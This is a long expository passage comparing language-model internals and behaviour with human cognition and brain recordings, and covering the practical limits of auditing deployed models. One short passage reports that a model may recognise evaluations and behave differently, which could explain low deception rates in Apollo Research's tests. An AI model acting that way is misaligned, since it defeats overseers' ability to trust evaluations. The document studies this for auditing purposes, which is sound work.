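In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues described language models' arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics". They found neurons that respond to simple patterns, such as a number in a certain range or a result with a certain last digit. Each neuron makes some answers a little more likely. In an invented example, one neuron favours every answer between 80 and 100, another every answer ending in 5, and a third every odd answer above 90. 95 gets the most support because it fits all three patterns, even though none of the neurons can add.

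These three accounts may conflict, or they may describe similar computations at different levels of detail. A neuron that favours answers ending in 5 might be responding to the ten-step dial, and several such neurons might make up one of Anthropic's paths. The studies also examined different models. None of the three accounts describes adding column by column and carrying digits to the left, so they are good evidence that these models don't use that algorithm, at least when they answer immediately. Written reasoning can follow the school method much more closely, as an earlier section described.

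At a coarser level, a model's steps can resemble a person's. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which it answered correctly without writing out any steps. They could read 21 from the activations first, then 42 several layers later, and finally 49. Most people would get the same results in the same order. So a model can break a calculation into the same steps as a person and still carry out each step differently. Whether it uses "the same algorithm" then depends on the size of the steps, which is why Pylyshyn insisted on specifying what counts as a single operation.

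### Prediction errors inside a language model

Some researchers have looked inside models for quantities from theories of human learning. One is the reward-prediction error, which is the reward someone gets minus the reward they expected. The learning rule in the dispute over Centaur multiplies this error by the learning rate *α*. If an alien with an estimated value of 0.5 hands over nothing, the error is −0.5. The idea became central to neuroscience in the 1990s, when researchers found that some dopamine neurons in monkeys fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse.

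Demircan and colleagues reported in 2024 that they had found something similar in Llama 3 70B. They gave the model three learning problems as text, including the two-step task. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Some of the features closely tracked a version of the prediction error that also takes account of expected future rewards:

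error = reward + *γ* × value of the next state − value of the current state,

where *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. When the researchers altered these features, they disrupted the model's later estimates of value, so the features seem to have been part of the computation and not just a by-product.

This bears on Centaur's low score for structure. Da Pelo and colleagues gave Centaur no credit for updating its estimates because its weights stay fixed during the task. Llama's weights were fixed too, yet its activations appear to have tracked prediction errors. Centaur is a fine-tuned version of a closely related model, so it may well do the same, but only an experiment on Centaur could confirm this.

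Demircan and colleagues compared the model with people only indirectly, through a mathematical rule that other researchers had proposed as an account of how people and animals learn. If the rule describes human learning poorly, the model's match to it is not evidence that the model resembles people. The quantity is also useful to almost any system that learns from rewards, and engineers use it in programs that nobody considers humanlike. And a sparse autoencoder produces so many features that a search will probably find some that correlate with almost any simple quantity. The interventions are therefore the most persuasive part of the study.

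### A structure likened to a global workspace

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues made a much broader comparison, with global workspace theory. According to this theory, specialised systems do most of the brain's work separately and unconsciously. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where many of these systems can read it. People can then talk about it, hold it in mind and reason with it. Bernard Baars proposed the theory in the 1980s, and Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a version based on neurons.

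The team started by looking for representations that a model is ready to put into words. They measured how a small change to the activations in one layer affects the scores of possible tokens, both immediately and later in the text. They averaged these effects over a thousand prompts, so that what remained was a general tendency to say a word and not its use in one sentence. The method is called the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of such effects. If *h* is the list of activations in a layer, *J* the averaged table and *W* the conversion that normally follows the last layer, then

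token scores = *W* × norm(*Jh*),

where "norm" is a standard rescaling. The highest scores give a short list of words that the activations incline the model to say.

These words often include some that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers included "spider". The team swapped the representation of "spider" for that of "ant", and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. This is a swap test of a two-step algorithm that first identifies the animal and then recalls how many legs it has. On 50 prompts of this kind, the swap produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

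Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly. This suggests that the model went through the intermediate step, and that the swap didn't work just because the representation of "spider" already contained some "8".

The result is also less vulnerable to Sutter and colleagues' objection than one from a trained map would be. The team calculated each word's representation in advance, without reference to any proposed algorithm, so they had much less room to fit the representations to one. However, the method can only identify things whose names are a single token long, which may account for some of the failures.

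The team calls the set of these representations the J-space. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations but plays a much larger part in reasoning. In another experiment, they split the representation of each intermediate concept into the part inside the J-space and the much larger part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, and swapping the outside part did so in 28%. When they swapped the outside part and also prevented it from influencing the J-space later on, the answer changed as predicted in 6% of trials.

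When the team removed the strongest J-space contents, the model could still classify the mood of a text or pick out an answer from a passage, but its accuracy on questions like the one about the spider fell almost to zero. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. This is good evidence that written reasoning can replace some of the computation the model would otherwise have to do internally.

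### What the comparison with people rests on

The team defined a workspace by functions such as report, deliberate control and reasoning, and showed that the J-space performs them. Dehaene and Naccache, whom Anthropic invited to comment, accept most of the parallels. They helped develop workspace theory, so they have some interest in seeing it confirmed, but they also list several differences.

| | Human workspace, according to the theory | J-space |
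|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Very small, with three or four items the usual estimate for working memory | About 25 active words, but only about six unrelated items from a list |
| Entry | A sudden, all-or-nothing "ignition" | A sharp switch in the middle layers, at least for ambiguous words |
| Keeping information active | Loops between brain areas | No loops within a forward pass |
| Earlier information | Fades within seconds | Attention can retrieve it from anywhere in the text |
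| Physical basis | Neurons with long connections | Ordinary units that also hold other information |

The evidence on entry comes from an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues mixed the representations of two countries in different proportions and inserted the mixture into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the activations reflected the proportions fairly smoothly. From about a third of the way through the network, they switched abruptly from one country to the other. The researchers say it is unclear whether this matches the competition for entry that the theory describes in the brain.

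Under Pylyshyn's standard, the difference in memory is the most serious, as it was for Centaur. Gurnee and colleagues found a shared way of organising information, which is more specific than matching answers but less specific than a shared algorithm. They don't claim to have found the full architecture that the theory attributes to the brain.

The human side of the comparison is also a disputed theory. Comparing the model with human data would be stronger, and Dehaene and Naccache suggest giving the model the same tests psychologists use on people. The team has tried a version of one of them. The model read a passage that hinted at France without naming it, and had to either name the country or name a different one. Removing "France" from the early J-space layers left the model able to name the country, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid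 it. Dehaene and Naccache compare this with the role of the prefrontal cortex, which helps people hold back an automatic response. People could do the same task, and an auditor could then check whether whatever makes them blurt out "France" has the same effect on the model.

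## Comparing model activity with brain recordings

Many comparisons between a model's internal computation and a person's rely on a theory of what people do. Brain recordings provide more direct evidence. Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of the brain called voxels, typically taking one image every second or two. Electrodes on the surface of the brain are much faster, but they cover only part of it, and researchers can usually use them only in patients who need them for medical reasons. With either method, researchers give people and a model the same text and measure how well the model's activations match the recordings.

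### Predicting the recordings by regression

The most common method predicts brain activity from activations. In one widely used dataset, nine people read 384 sentences in a scanner. To compare them with GPT-2 XL, the largest version of a model OpenAI released in 2019, researchers run the model on the same sentences and save the activations from one layer. The layer has 1,600 activations for each token. Since fMRI is too slow to separate the words, the researchers add up or average the tokens, which leaves 1,600 numbers for each sentence. For every voxel, they then look for the weights that best convert those numbers into the voxel's activity:

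predicted activity = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₆₀₀*x*₁₆₀₀.

The regression has more weights than there are sentences, so it could fit the recordings perfectly, including the noise. Researchers therefore use ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and test it on sentences they left out of the fitting. The "brain score" is either the correlation between the predicted and recorded activity or the share of the variance that the predictions explain. Researchers usually calculate a score for every layer and often report the highest.

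Comparing model activity with brain recordings essentially means training a probe to predict a voxel's activity instead of a label, so a good score doesn't show that the model uses the information the way the brain does.

### Comparing which items each system treats as similar

Representational similarity analysis compares a model with the brain without fitting any weights. Researchers measure how similar the model's activations are for each pair of items, do the same with the brain recordings, and correlate the two sets of similarities. Here is an invented example with three words.

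| Pair | Similarity in the model | Similarity in the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Lion and tiger | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Lion and spoon | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Tiger and spoon | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The two columns have a correlation of about 0.94, because in both systems the animals are more similar to each other than to the spoon. A real study would have far more pairs (73,536 for 384 sentences). The method is convenient because it doesn't require matching individual activations to voxels. But any system that separates animals from cutlery would get a high correlation on this example, whatever procedure it used.

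*The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) tested a related measure called CKA, which also compares patterns of similarity and runs from 0 to 1. The researchers trained a language model with an extra objective that pulled its activations towards fMRI data for 627 sentences. CKA was 0.095 without this objective and 0.337 with it. Training on broken targets, which no longer matched the brain's responses to the sentences, still produced most of the score. The real recordings added a small but reliable amount.

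### The noise ceiling

A person's brain doesn't respond to the same sentence in exactly the same way twice, so no model can predict the recordings perfectly. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could get, given this variation.

Suppose the sentence accounts for 25% of the variance in a voxel's activity and the rest is noise. Two recordings of the same person reading the same sentences will then have a correlation of about 0.25. A perfect model would predict everything except the noise, so its correlation with one recording would be √0.25 = 0.5. If a real model has a correlation of 0.4, it explains 0.4² = 16% of the total variance, and

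0.16 / 0.25 = 64%

of the explainable variance. Researchers can also divide the correlations themselves, which gives 0.4 / 0.5 = 80%. A reader therefore needs to know which of the three percentages a paper reports.

Estimating the ceiling is harder. *Improve Language Model and Brain Alignment via Associative Memory* (2025) does so by predicting some people's brain activity from other people's, but the other people's recordings are noisy too. If two people in the example had identical responses apart from the noise, their recordings would have a correlation of only 0.25. With that as the ceiling, the model with a correlation of 0.4 would score 160%. A score near 100% may therefore just mean that the estimated ceiling is too low.

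### The case for shared computation

The claim that language models predict activity in the brain's language areas especially well goes back to *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021), which compared 43 models with three sets of recordings. GPT-2 XL scored best, reaching 100% of the explainable variance in one dataset. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict brain activity better. Even untrained networks, which have random weights, did well, so the team concluded that a model's architecture contributes substantially to the fit.

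Schrimpf and colleagues took these results as evidence that prediction fundamentally shapes how people understand language. This fits predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly guesses what is coming and corrects itself when wrong. The theory also has independent support. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* cites many studies in which the brain's electrical activity changes when a word is unexpected.

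The argument has some force. These models learned from text, not brain recordings, and if the fit were a coincidence, there would be no obvious reason for it to improve as models get better at predicting words. Two systems that learn the same job may well arrive at similar solutions.

A model that predicts words better usually also represents meaning, grammar and topic better, and any of these could improve its fit to brain recordings. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* proposes that models match brain activity because they discover useful features of language while learning to predict. The brain could have acquired the same features in some other way.

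### Controls for position, length and word meaning

In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed the same three datasets to find out what GPT-2 XL was predicting.

They first examined how researchers split the data into training and test sets. In the main dataset, people read passages of three or four sentences, and the scanner took one image after each sentence. Brain activity changes slowly, so images from the same passage look alike whatever the passage says. Earlier studies had assigned sentences to training and test at random. A regression could then train on the first, second and fourth sentences of a passage and predict the image for the third just by identifying which passage it came from.

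To measure this effect, the team built a model that represents only which passage an image came from and how close together the images were in time, with no information about language. With the random split, it beat GPT-2 XL. It also accounted for 82% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in the dataset's first experiment and 63% in the second.

The team then kept each passage entirely in training or entirely in test. GPT-2 XL's middle layers fitted best with this split, although they had fitted worst with the random one. A different split could therefore reverse a claim about which layer matches the brain. With this split, GPT-2 XL also did no better than chance on another dataset, in which five people listened to stories.

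The success of untrained networks also had a simple explanation. Sentence length and position in the passage accounted for 98% of what an untrained GPT-2 XL explained in the first experiment and 100% in the second. GPT-2 adds a list of numbers to each token to mark its position, and even random lists make sentences in the same position look similar. Longer sentences also produce larger totals when researchers add up the activations. (This last effect depends on adding up the tokens, as Feghhi and colleagues did. Earlier studies of this dataset used only the last token, so length may not explain their results in the same way.)

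For the trained model, the team added more features one at a time and calculated how much of the variance explained by GPT-2 XL these features accounted for.

| Features | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39% | 61% |
| Also the meaning of each word, ignoring context | 81% | 90% |
| Also which sense of each word applies | 86% | 93% |
| Also sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

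Most of the fit therefore doesn't depend on sophisticated processing of context by GPT-2 XL. The table suggests that the network and the brain both distinguish sentences largely by the words in them. That doesn't show that the fit is an artefact, because word meaning is part of understanding language. The last row overstates how much the simple features explain, because the team derived the measure of sentence structure from a language model's activations.

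The datasets are small, and GPT-2 XL's activity explained only about 3% of the raw variance in the brain's language areas. Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge that context might matter more in datasets with many more recordings per person.

In the remaining dataset, electrodes recorded five people's brain activity as they read eight-word sentences. Word position alone accounted for 82% of what the trained GPT-2 XL explained. Position may not be a trivial factor, since earlier researchers had linked the position signal to how people build up a sentence's meaning. But a system that only counted words could predict much of the same signal.

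### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Later work has confirmed the fit but made it less clear that shared computation explains it. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) again found that information about position matters a great deal. The highest correlation was 0.65, for OPT-2.7B, which reads from left to right. The highest among models that read in both directions was 0.46. The researchers also ran three additional transformers through the same procedure as a control and concluded that the fit is specific to human language, which would mean that being a transformer isn't enough to produce it.

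The fit between model activity and brain recordings also holds across languages. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found it in people who listened to stories in Mandarin, English or French, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one dataset. But the study supported neither of the two popular explanations it tested. If the fit came from prediction, the best-fitting layers should be related to how surprising the words are, and if it came from compressing information, to how many dimensions the activations use. Neither measure reproduced how the fit varied across layers. The paper concludes that the fit is "less informative about shared computational mechanisms" than researchers had thought.

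*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Xiao Jia, 2026) set a much stricter standard with four tests. A model's predictions have to beat controls such as random features and activations shifted in time. Its pattern of fit across brain areas has to resemble the pattern between one brain recording and another. Removing a supposed mechanism from the model has to worsen the matching predictions. Finally, the score has to be a reasonable share of the noise ceiling. None of the 146 cases passed any of the tests, although an artificial signal that Jia planted in simulated data passed all four.

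This is weaker evidence against shared computation than it sounds, because only 35 of the 414 comparisons in the first test had a positive correlation before any controls. The analysis mostly failed to find the usual fit, so it provides little evidence about what causes the fit in studies that do find it.

Researchers can also deliberately change how well a model matches brain activity. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) fine-tuned one model to keep its match and another to lose it. The second model matched much less well, especially in language areas. Comparing the abilities of two such models can help show whether those abilities depend on whatever matches the brain, which a correlation alone can't show. But the training would have to leave everything else unchanged, which is difficult to guarantee.

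### Centaur's brain results

Centaur was trained on people's choices, without any brain recordings. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this training also made the model's activations more like brain activity.

They used fMRI recordings of 94 people who each made 300 choices in the two-step task, with either the magic-carpet story or an abstract version. They averaged the voxels within each brain region and saved Centaur's activations before each choice and after each outcome. For each person and region, they fitted a regression on two blocks of the scanning session and tested it on the third. Holding out a whole block avoids most of the problem that Feghhi and colleagues found with random splits.

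Centaur's activations predicted the recordings better than Llama's did at every layer the team compared. They also predicted them much better than the internal quantities of a conventional psychological model did. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, the highest correlation was about 0.37, which corresponds to roughly 14% of the variance before adjusting for noise.

The second test used brain recordings of five people who each read 1,000 six-word sentences. Fine-tuning improved the correlation by only 0.007 when the team pooled the layers (*p* = 0.045), and the difference was not significant at any single layer. The result supports the more modest claim that fine-tuning didn't damage the fit on an unrelated task, which is mainly what Binz and colleagues wanted to check.

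The gain on the two-step task is evidence that fine-tuning changed something relevant to the brain recordings. But Centaur had learned to predict choices in tasks of this type, and people's choices affect which button they press and what they see next. A network that better represents the coming choice could also better predict activity in movement and visual areas, however it arrives at the choice. One could test this by adding the choices and rewards to the regression as separate features and checking whether Centaur's activations still improve the predictions.

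### High similarity without reading a model's activations

Da Pelo and colleagues tried to show that high similarity to brain data is easy to get. They used the same set of fMRI recordings but asked general-purpose models to write down the brain activity, instead of looking inside the models.

The researchers chose the 14 regions that were most consistently active and included an example list of their activity levels in the instructions. For each of 300 decisions, the model had to make a choice and produce 14 numbers. The average correlation between those numbers and a human brain recording of the corresponding decision was 0.93 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.92 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.86 for GPT-5.1. The models got the relative pattern right, but their numbers were often far from the recorded ones.

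These correlations are much higher than Centaur's 0.37, but they measure something different. Centaur's figure measures how well the model predicts the rise and fall of a region's activity from one moment to the next, while these correlations measure how well a model predicts which regions are more active than others at a given moment. Da Pelo and colleagues warn that their experiment is not a strict replication and that the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

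| Region | Person, first decision | Person, second decision | Copied list, both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Movement | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Reward | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The copied list has a correlation of over 0.99 with the person's activity on both decisions. But it never changes, so it can't predict that the reward region will be more active the second time. A model that just repeated the example in its instructions might do very well on this measure, and Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of their result. They could measure how much by scoring the example list on its own, or by comparing each of the model's answers with the recording of a different decision.

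A model might also encode general information about which brain regions a task involves. Researchers have long used such information to predict brain activity. *Predicting brain activation maps for arbitrary tasks with cognitive encoding models* does so from a list of the mental functions each task requires, such as attention or memory. Someone who has read a neuroscience textbook could guess that looking at pictures and pressing buttons will activate areas for vision and movement.

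The LAPITHS experiment is therefore a good reason to distrust high correlations across regions, but it doesn't explain Centaur's lead over Llama, which came from a harder test.

### What brain recordings can add

The multiplication example shows why a good fit doesn't establish a shared algorithm. Suppose the pupil works out 12 × 13 and many similar products in a brain scanner, and an auditor uses regression to predict the pupil's brain activity from the numbers in the computer's memory. If parts of the pupil's brain are more active for larger numbers, the regression will fit well because the computer stores those numbers too, even though the pupil uses long multiplication and the computer shifts binary strings.

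To tell the two algorithms apart, the auditor would need to look for intermediate results. The pupil gets 36 and 120 on the way to 156, while the computer gets 96 and 48. Recordings showing that the pupil's brain represents 36 and then 120 would be evidence that the pupil doesn't multiply like the computer. Current recordings may be too coarse to detect specific numbers, but the same reasoning applies to larger differences. If a brain area clearly distinguishes "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog", a model that represents both sentences identically can't fully explain what that area does.

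Recordings can also help locate a stage of processing, because electrodes are fast enough to show whether one type of information appears before another. An auditor could compare that order with the order across a model's layers. As with eye movements, the match would need to hold for more than one model and measure. Even then, the brain and the model could carry out each stage differently.

Brain recordings are also mostly correlational. Researchers can rarely swap one representation for another in a person, as they can in a language model, so they have difficulty showing that the brain activity a model predicts produced the person's answer.

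### Differences between human brains

Auditors also have to allow for differences between human brains. Jia tested whether one brain recording could pass as a model of another. Recordings from repeated runs passed on all nine versions of the measure in one dataset, but recordings from different people passed on none in another. Part of the reason may be that electrodes cover different areas in different patients. Still, if one person's brain fails as a model of another's, a language model's failure on the same test doesn't show that it is unlike a human.

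A fairer standard is whether a machine differs from people more than people differ from each other. To apply it, an auditor also has to compare people with each other, using the same measure and a similar amount of data.

People may also use different strategies for the same task. In the two-step task, for example, some people plan and others repeat rewarded choices. If an auditor averages their brain activity, the result might describe none of them. It would be better to group people by strategy first, then test whether the machine matches one of the groups. An auditor should not expect even a strongly equivalent model of a person who plans to match the brain activity of someone who doesn't.

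## Practical obstacles to auditing deployed systems

Nearly all the studies of internal computation described so far used either a model whose weights anyone can download or one built by the researchers' own employer. Outside auditors of most commercial AI systems have neither kind of access. They send text to a company's servers and get text back, and may not know what happens in between.

### What each level of access allows

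In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) use the term "black-box access" for cases where an auditor can only query a system and observe its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access lets an auditor inspect and change everything inside the model. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most current third-party evaluations are black-box.

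Labels such as "grey-box" are too loose for an auditor to work out which tests are possible. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts fine-tuning a model on one's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues' table puts it at a deeper level. Listing what the auditor can access is clearer than using these labels.

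| What the auditor can reach | What the auditor can test |
|---|---|
| Answers and visible actions | Patterns of errors and choices, and conduct on open problems |
| Token probabilities | How strongly the model favours each option |
| The raw chain of thought | Whether it mentions a hint, or follows the steps in a person's transcript |
| A chain of thought the auditor can edit | Whether the answer depends on a particular step |
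| Activations, to read only | Probes, changes from layer to layer, and comparisons with brain recordings |
| Activations, to read and change | Swap tests of a proposed algorithm |
| Training data | Whether the model has seen the task, or people's results on it |

An auditor who has the weights can do everything in the table except the last row. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that even white-box access usually leaves out the training data. An auditor without permission to change activations can still find evidence against strong equivalence, but can't directly test whether a proposed algorithm is the one the model uses.

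### Hidden reasoning

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all hide the raw chain of thought of their main commercial models. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, no setting returns it. Developers can ask for a summary, which a different model writes. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 return no reasoning text unless developers ask for it. These models may also refuse to repeat their internal reasoning in their answers.

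OpenAI also withholds the text and gives developers an encrypted version to pass back in later requests. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement, with an encrypted record of each thought and an optional summary that may be empty. Anthropic used to be more open. According to *extended thinking*, an older version of its guide, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, and customers who needed the same from Claude 4 models could contact the sales team.

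Anthropic's current guide includes an example in which Claude finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summary lists three divisions:

1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
462 = 3 × 147 + 21
147 = 7 × 21 + 0

These are the steps of Euclid's algorithm, and the answer is 21. But the summary doesn't show whether the model used the algorithm from the start or first tried to factorise both numbers. Someone scoring trial and revision would want to know about any abandoned attempt.

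Summaries also make hint tests ambiguous. If a summary doesn't mention a hint, the audited model may never have mentioned it, or the summarizing model may have left it out.

Tests that alter the reasoning are no longer possible on these models. When a developer sends a hidden block of Claude's reasoning back in a later request, the server decrypts the original and ignores any text put in its place. Auditors can't always make a model answer without reasoning either, because Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra reject requests to turn reasoning off. (Claude Haiku 5.5 accepts them except at its two highest effort settings.)

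Auditors can still measure how much reasoning a model produces. OpenAI reports the exact number of reasoning tokens, and Anthropic bills for the full reasoning even when the text is hidden. Researchers could therefore repeat Arthur's comparison between token counts and people's response times on the newest models, though finding the same problems difficult is only weak evidence that models and people solve them the same way.

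### Products with several parts

A commercial product may contain more than one model. Suppose it sends easy requests to a small model and hard ones to a large one, and an auditor gives it Sternberg's memory task, counting tokens instead of milliseconds. The small model always uses 400 tokens and the large one always uses 628, whatever the length of the list. If the product sends a list of *n* digits to the large model with probability *n*/6, the average is

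400 × (1 − *n*/6) + 628 × *n*/6 = 400 + 38*n* tokens.

Average token use rises in a straight line with the length of the list, as response time did in Sternberg's experiments with people, but neither model does any extra work for a longer list. An auditor who kept only the averages would miss this. It would show in the individual runs, because with a list of three digits every run would take either 400 or 628 tokens, and none would be near the average of 514.

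Tools cause a different problem. If a model sends 12 × 13 to a calculator, its activations may contain no multiplication, so a search for its multiplication algorithm would find nothing. An agent can also hand parts of a job to other agents, each with its own forward passes. Richardson and colleagues note that most deployed systems combine several of the kinds they coded, so their verdict on one kind may not apply to a real product.

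The software around a model can also produce behaviour that looks like the model's judgement. In the ill-posed problem probe, a solver gets credit for noticing missing facts, but it could earn that credit because a hidden instruction tells it to ask about them or because a filter blocks overconfident answers. Casper and colleagues point out that auditors with black-box access can't study such filters separately from the model. Charnock and colleagues therefore include the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, even in the lowest level of information they describe. They include the design of an agent's scaffold only in the highest level.

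OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models reuse hidden reasoning from previous turns by default. If an auditor disputes an answer and the model keeps the same answer, it may be relying on an argument the auditor never saw. Developers can restrict the model to reasoning from the current turn, and an audit should report which setting it used.

Long runs are hard to trace even with full access. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, and each passes on 8,192 activations per token, which comes to about 1.3 megabytes per token at two bytes per activation. OpenAI warns that its models may write tens of thousands of reasoning tokens on a complex problem, and 50,000 tokens from a model of Llama's size would fill about 66 gigabytes. An auditor could store that much data but would have trouble interpreting it, because current methods often give an incomplete explanation of even a single short prompt. The auditor would probably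 have to choose a few moments in a run, such as when the agent changes its plan, and could miss an important step elsewhere.

### Changing versions and varying answers

A deployed model may be updated during an audit, so an auditor may end up testing two different versions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model's default version under an undated name, so the name wouldn't reveal an update. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators continued access to the same version so that others can repeat their tests. Without that access, an auditor can at least ask the same questions at the start and end of the audit. A large difference in the answers would show that something had changed, though matching answers wouldn't prove that the model was the same.

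The reasoning a provider shows can also change. *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a post by JD42 on OpenAI's forum, reports that one summary setting had stopped returning text. *Missing Gemini thought summaries* describes a similar problem with Gemini 3 Pro Preview. These are individual complaints and may describe bugs, but a bug could also spoil an audit.

Even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question. Setting the temperature to zero, which is supposed to prevent this, never guaranteed identical outputs, according to All Things How, a site that publishes technical guides. GPT 6 Astra doesn't accept a temperature setting while reasoning is on, according to LiteLLM's *gpt 6 astra*.

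So an auditor has to repeat each test, often many times. If a model makes a certain mistake half the time, an estimate of that rate from 25 runs has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 25) = 0.1,

or 10 percentage points. Reducing this to 2.5 points takes 400 runs, which comes to 12,000 runs for a set of 30 tasks.

When a model answers immediately, token probabilities from a single forward pass can show, for example, that it gives one option 60% and the other 40%. They are much less helpful when the model reasons first. After writing an argument for option A, it may give A a probability of 99%, even though it would have argued for B in four runs out of ten.

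### Recognising a test

A model may behave differently when it detects a test. Charnock and colleagues mention that Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had low rates of deception in Apollo's tests, but this could have been because it recognised them as tests. If a system behaves this way, or if the company later deploys another version, the results of a black-box audit are not guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, although *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* claims that they are.

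A process audit can go wrong if the model recognises an experiment and imitates the published result. Pylyshyn suspected that the people who imagined looking across Kosslyn's map were acting out what they knew about real maps. A language model's training data may include the same knowledge, as well as accounts of Kosslyn's experiment.

A model may have seen descriptions of people's mistakes in published experiments, which could make it look more human in a process audit than it is. This adds to the usual contamination problem, where a model looks more capable than it is because it has seen the right answers. The Stroop task, the two-step task and Sternberg's experiment are all in the literature, and Psych-101 contains people's actual choices.

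OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra's knowledge cutoff as April 30, 2026. Anything published before then could have been in its training data, although the date doesn't show whether a particular paper was. A task published later is safer, but only until a company trains its next model. Searching the training data would be the strongest check, and Charnock and colleagues include controlled searches in their most open level of disclosure. But a search could miss a translation or a loose paraphrase of the task. Casper and colleagues also warn that developers who know which behavioural tests an auditor will use can change a model's answers on those tests without changing how it reasons in general.

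### Open-weight models as substitutes

Researchers can avoid most of these restrictions by studying a model with public weights, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. They can keep a fixed copy, read its whole chain of thought and change its activations. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to display the model's raw reasoning and adds that OpenAI's hosted models don't offer this feature.

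A result on an open model can refute a general claim. For example, Demircan and colleagues' experiment on Llama is evidence against the assumption that a language model with fixed weights can never update its estimates during a task. It doesn't show that any particular closed model does so.

Some findings from open models also apply to closed ones. Casper and colleagues report that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using the internals of an open model, and then tried the attacks on the closed models. The models must have shared some weakness, but this doesn't show that they use the same algorithm for a task such as arithmetic.

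An auditor shouldn't assume that gpt-oss works like GPT-6 Astra just because the same company made both. In Jia and Mu's experiment, Llama followed planted errors far more often than the DeepSeek model did, although both are transformers of similar size. Differences in training may explain the gap.

Open models are best used to produce predictions that an auditor can test on closed ones. Suppose researchers found the two-path method of addition in an open model. An auditor could give a closed model thousands of sums and look only at its answers. Wrong answers that were off by exactly ten, some too high and some too low, would suggest that the closed model used the same method. Errors in the last digit would be evidence against this.

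### Researchers inside companies and visitors from outside

Anthropic's researchers could trace addition in Claude and swap "spider" for "ant" because they work for the company that built it. Such access is currently the most direct way to study a closed model, but outsiders can't repeat the experiments on the same model. Dehaene and Naccache, for example, could comment on Anthropic's workspace findings but couldn't repeat the experiments behind them. A company also has some interest in which results it publishes.

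A company can also give outsiders a very small amount of internal information. Charnock and colleagues mention that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, once received confirmation from OpenAI that its findings didn't contradict OpenAI's own. This was somewhat useful, but METR couldn't use it to check how OpenAI had done its tests.

Casper and colleagues describe ways to give auditors more access without handing over the weights. In one, auditors send their programs to the developer's servers, which run them on the model and return the results. Auditors could first write and debug each program on a mock version of the model. This arrangement would suit a swap test, because the auditor can specify in advance which activations to exchange and what the answer should become. It would be less convenient for exploratory work, in which each result determines what the researcher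 examines next.

Auditors could work on the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries, already sends them into nuclear facilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* also describes "clean rooms", isolated environments for analysing sensitive information with less risk of a leak. Some technical alternatives are less practical for now. For example, secure enclaves are meant to let an outsider run an analysis without seeing the underlying data, but they still require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

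Auditors need time as well as access. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. A week is enough to run a set of one-minute tasks on a model, and the auditor can test people before or afterwards. But it is probably too short to form a hypothesis about an algorithm, find the relevant activations and run the controls. If the evaluation takes longer, the developer may change the model before releasing it.

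### Developers' reasons for restricting access

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. Researchers have used token probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture, and more detailed internal information could reveal some of its weights. Anthropic gives "preventing misuse" as its reason for returning summaries instead of raw reasoning. Competitors could also train their own models on the reasoning text. DeepSeek made its model in Jia and Mu's experiment by training a Qwen model on the output of its larger R1, which shows how useful such text can be. This is an ordinary way to build a smaller model when the developer permits it, but a rival could do it without permission.

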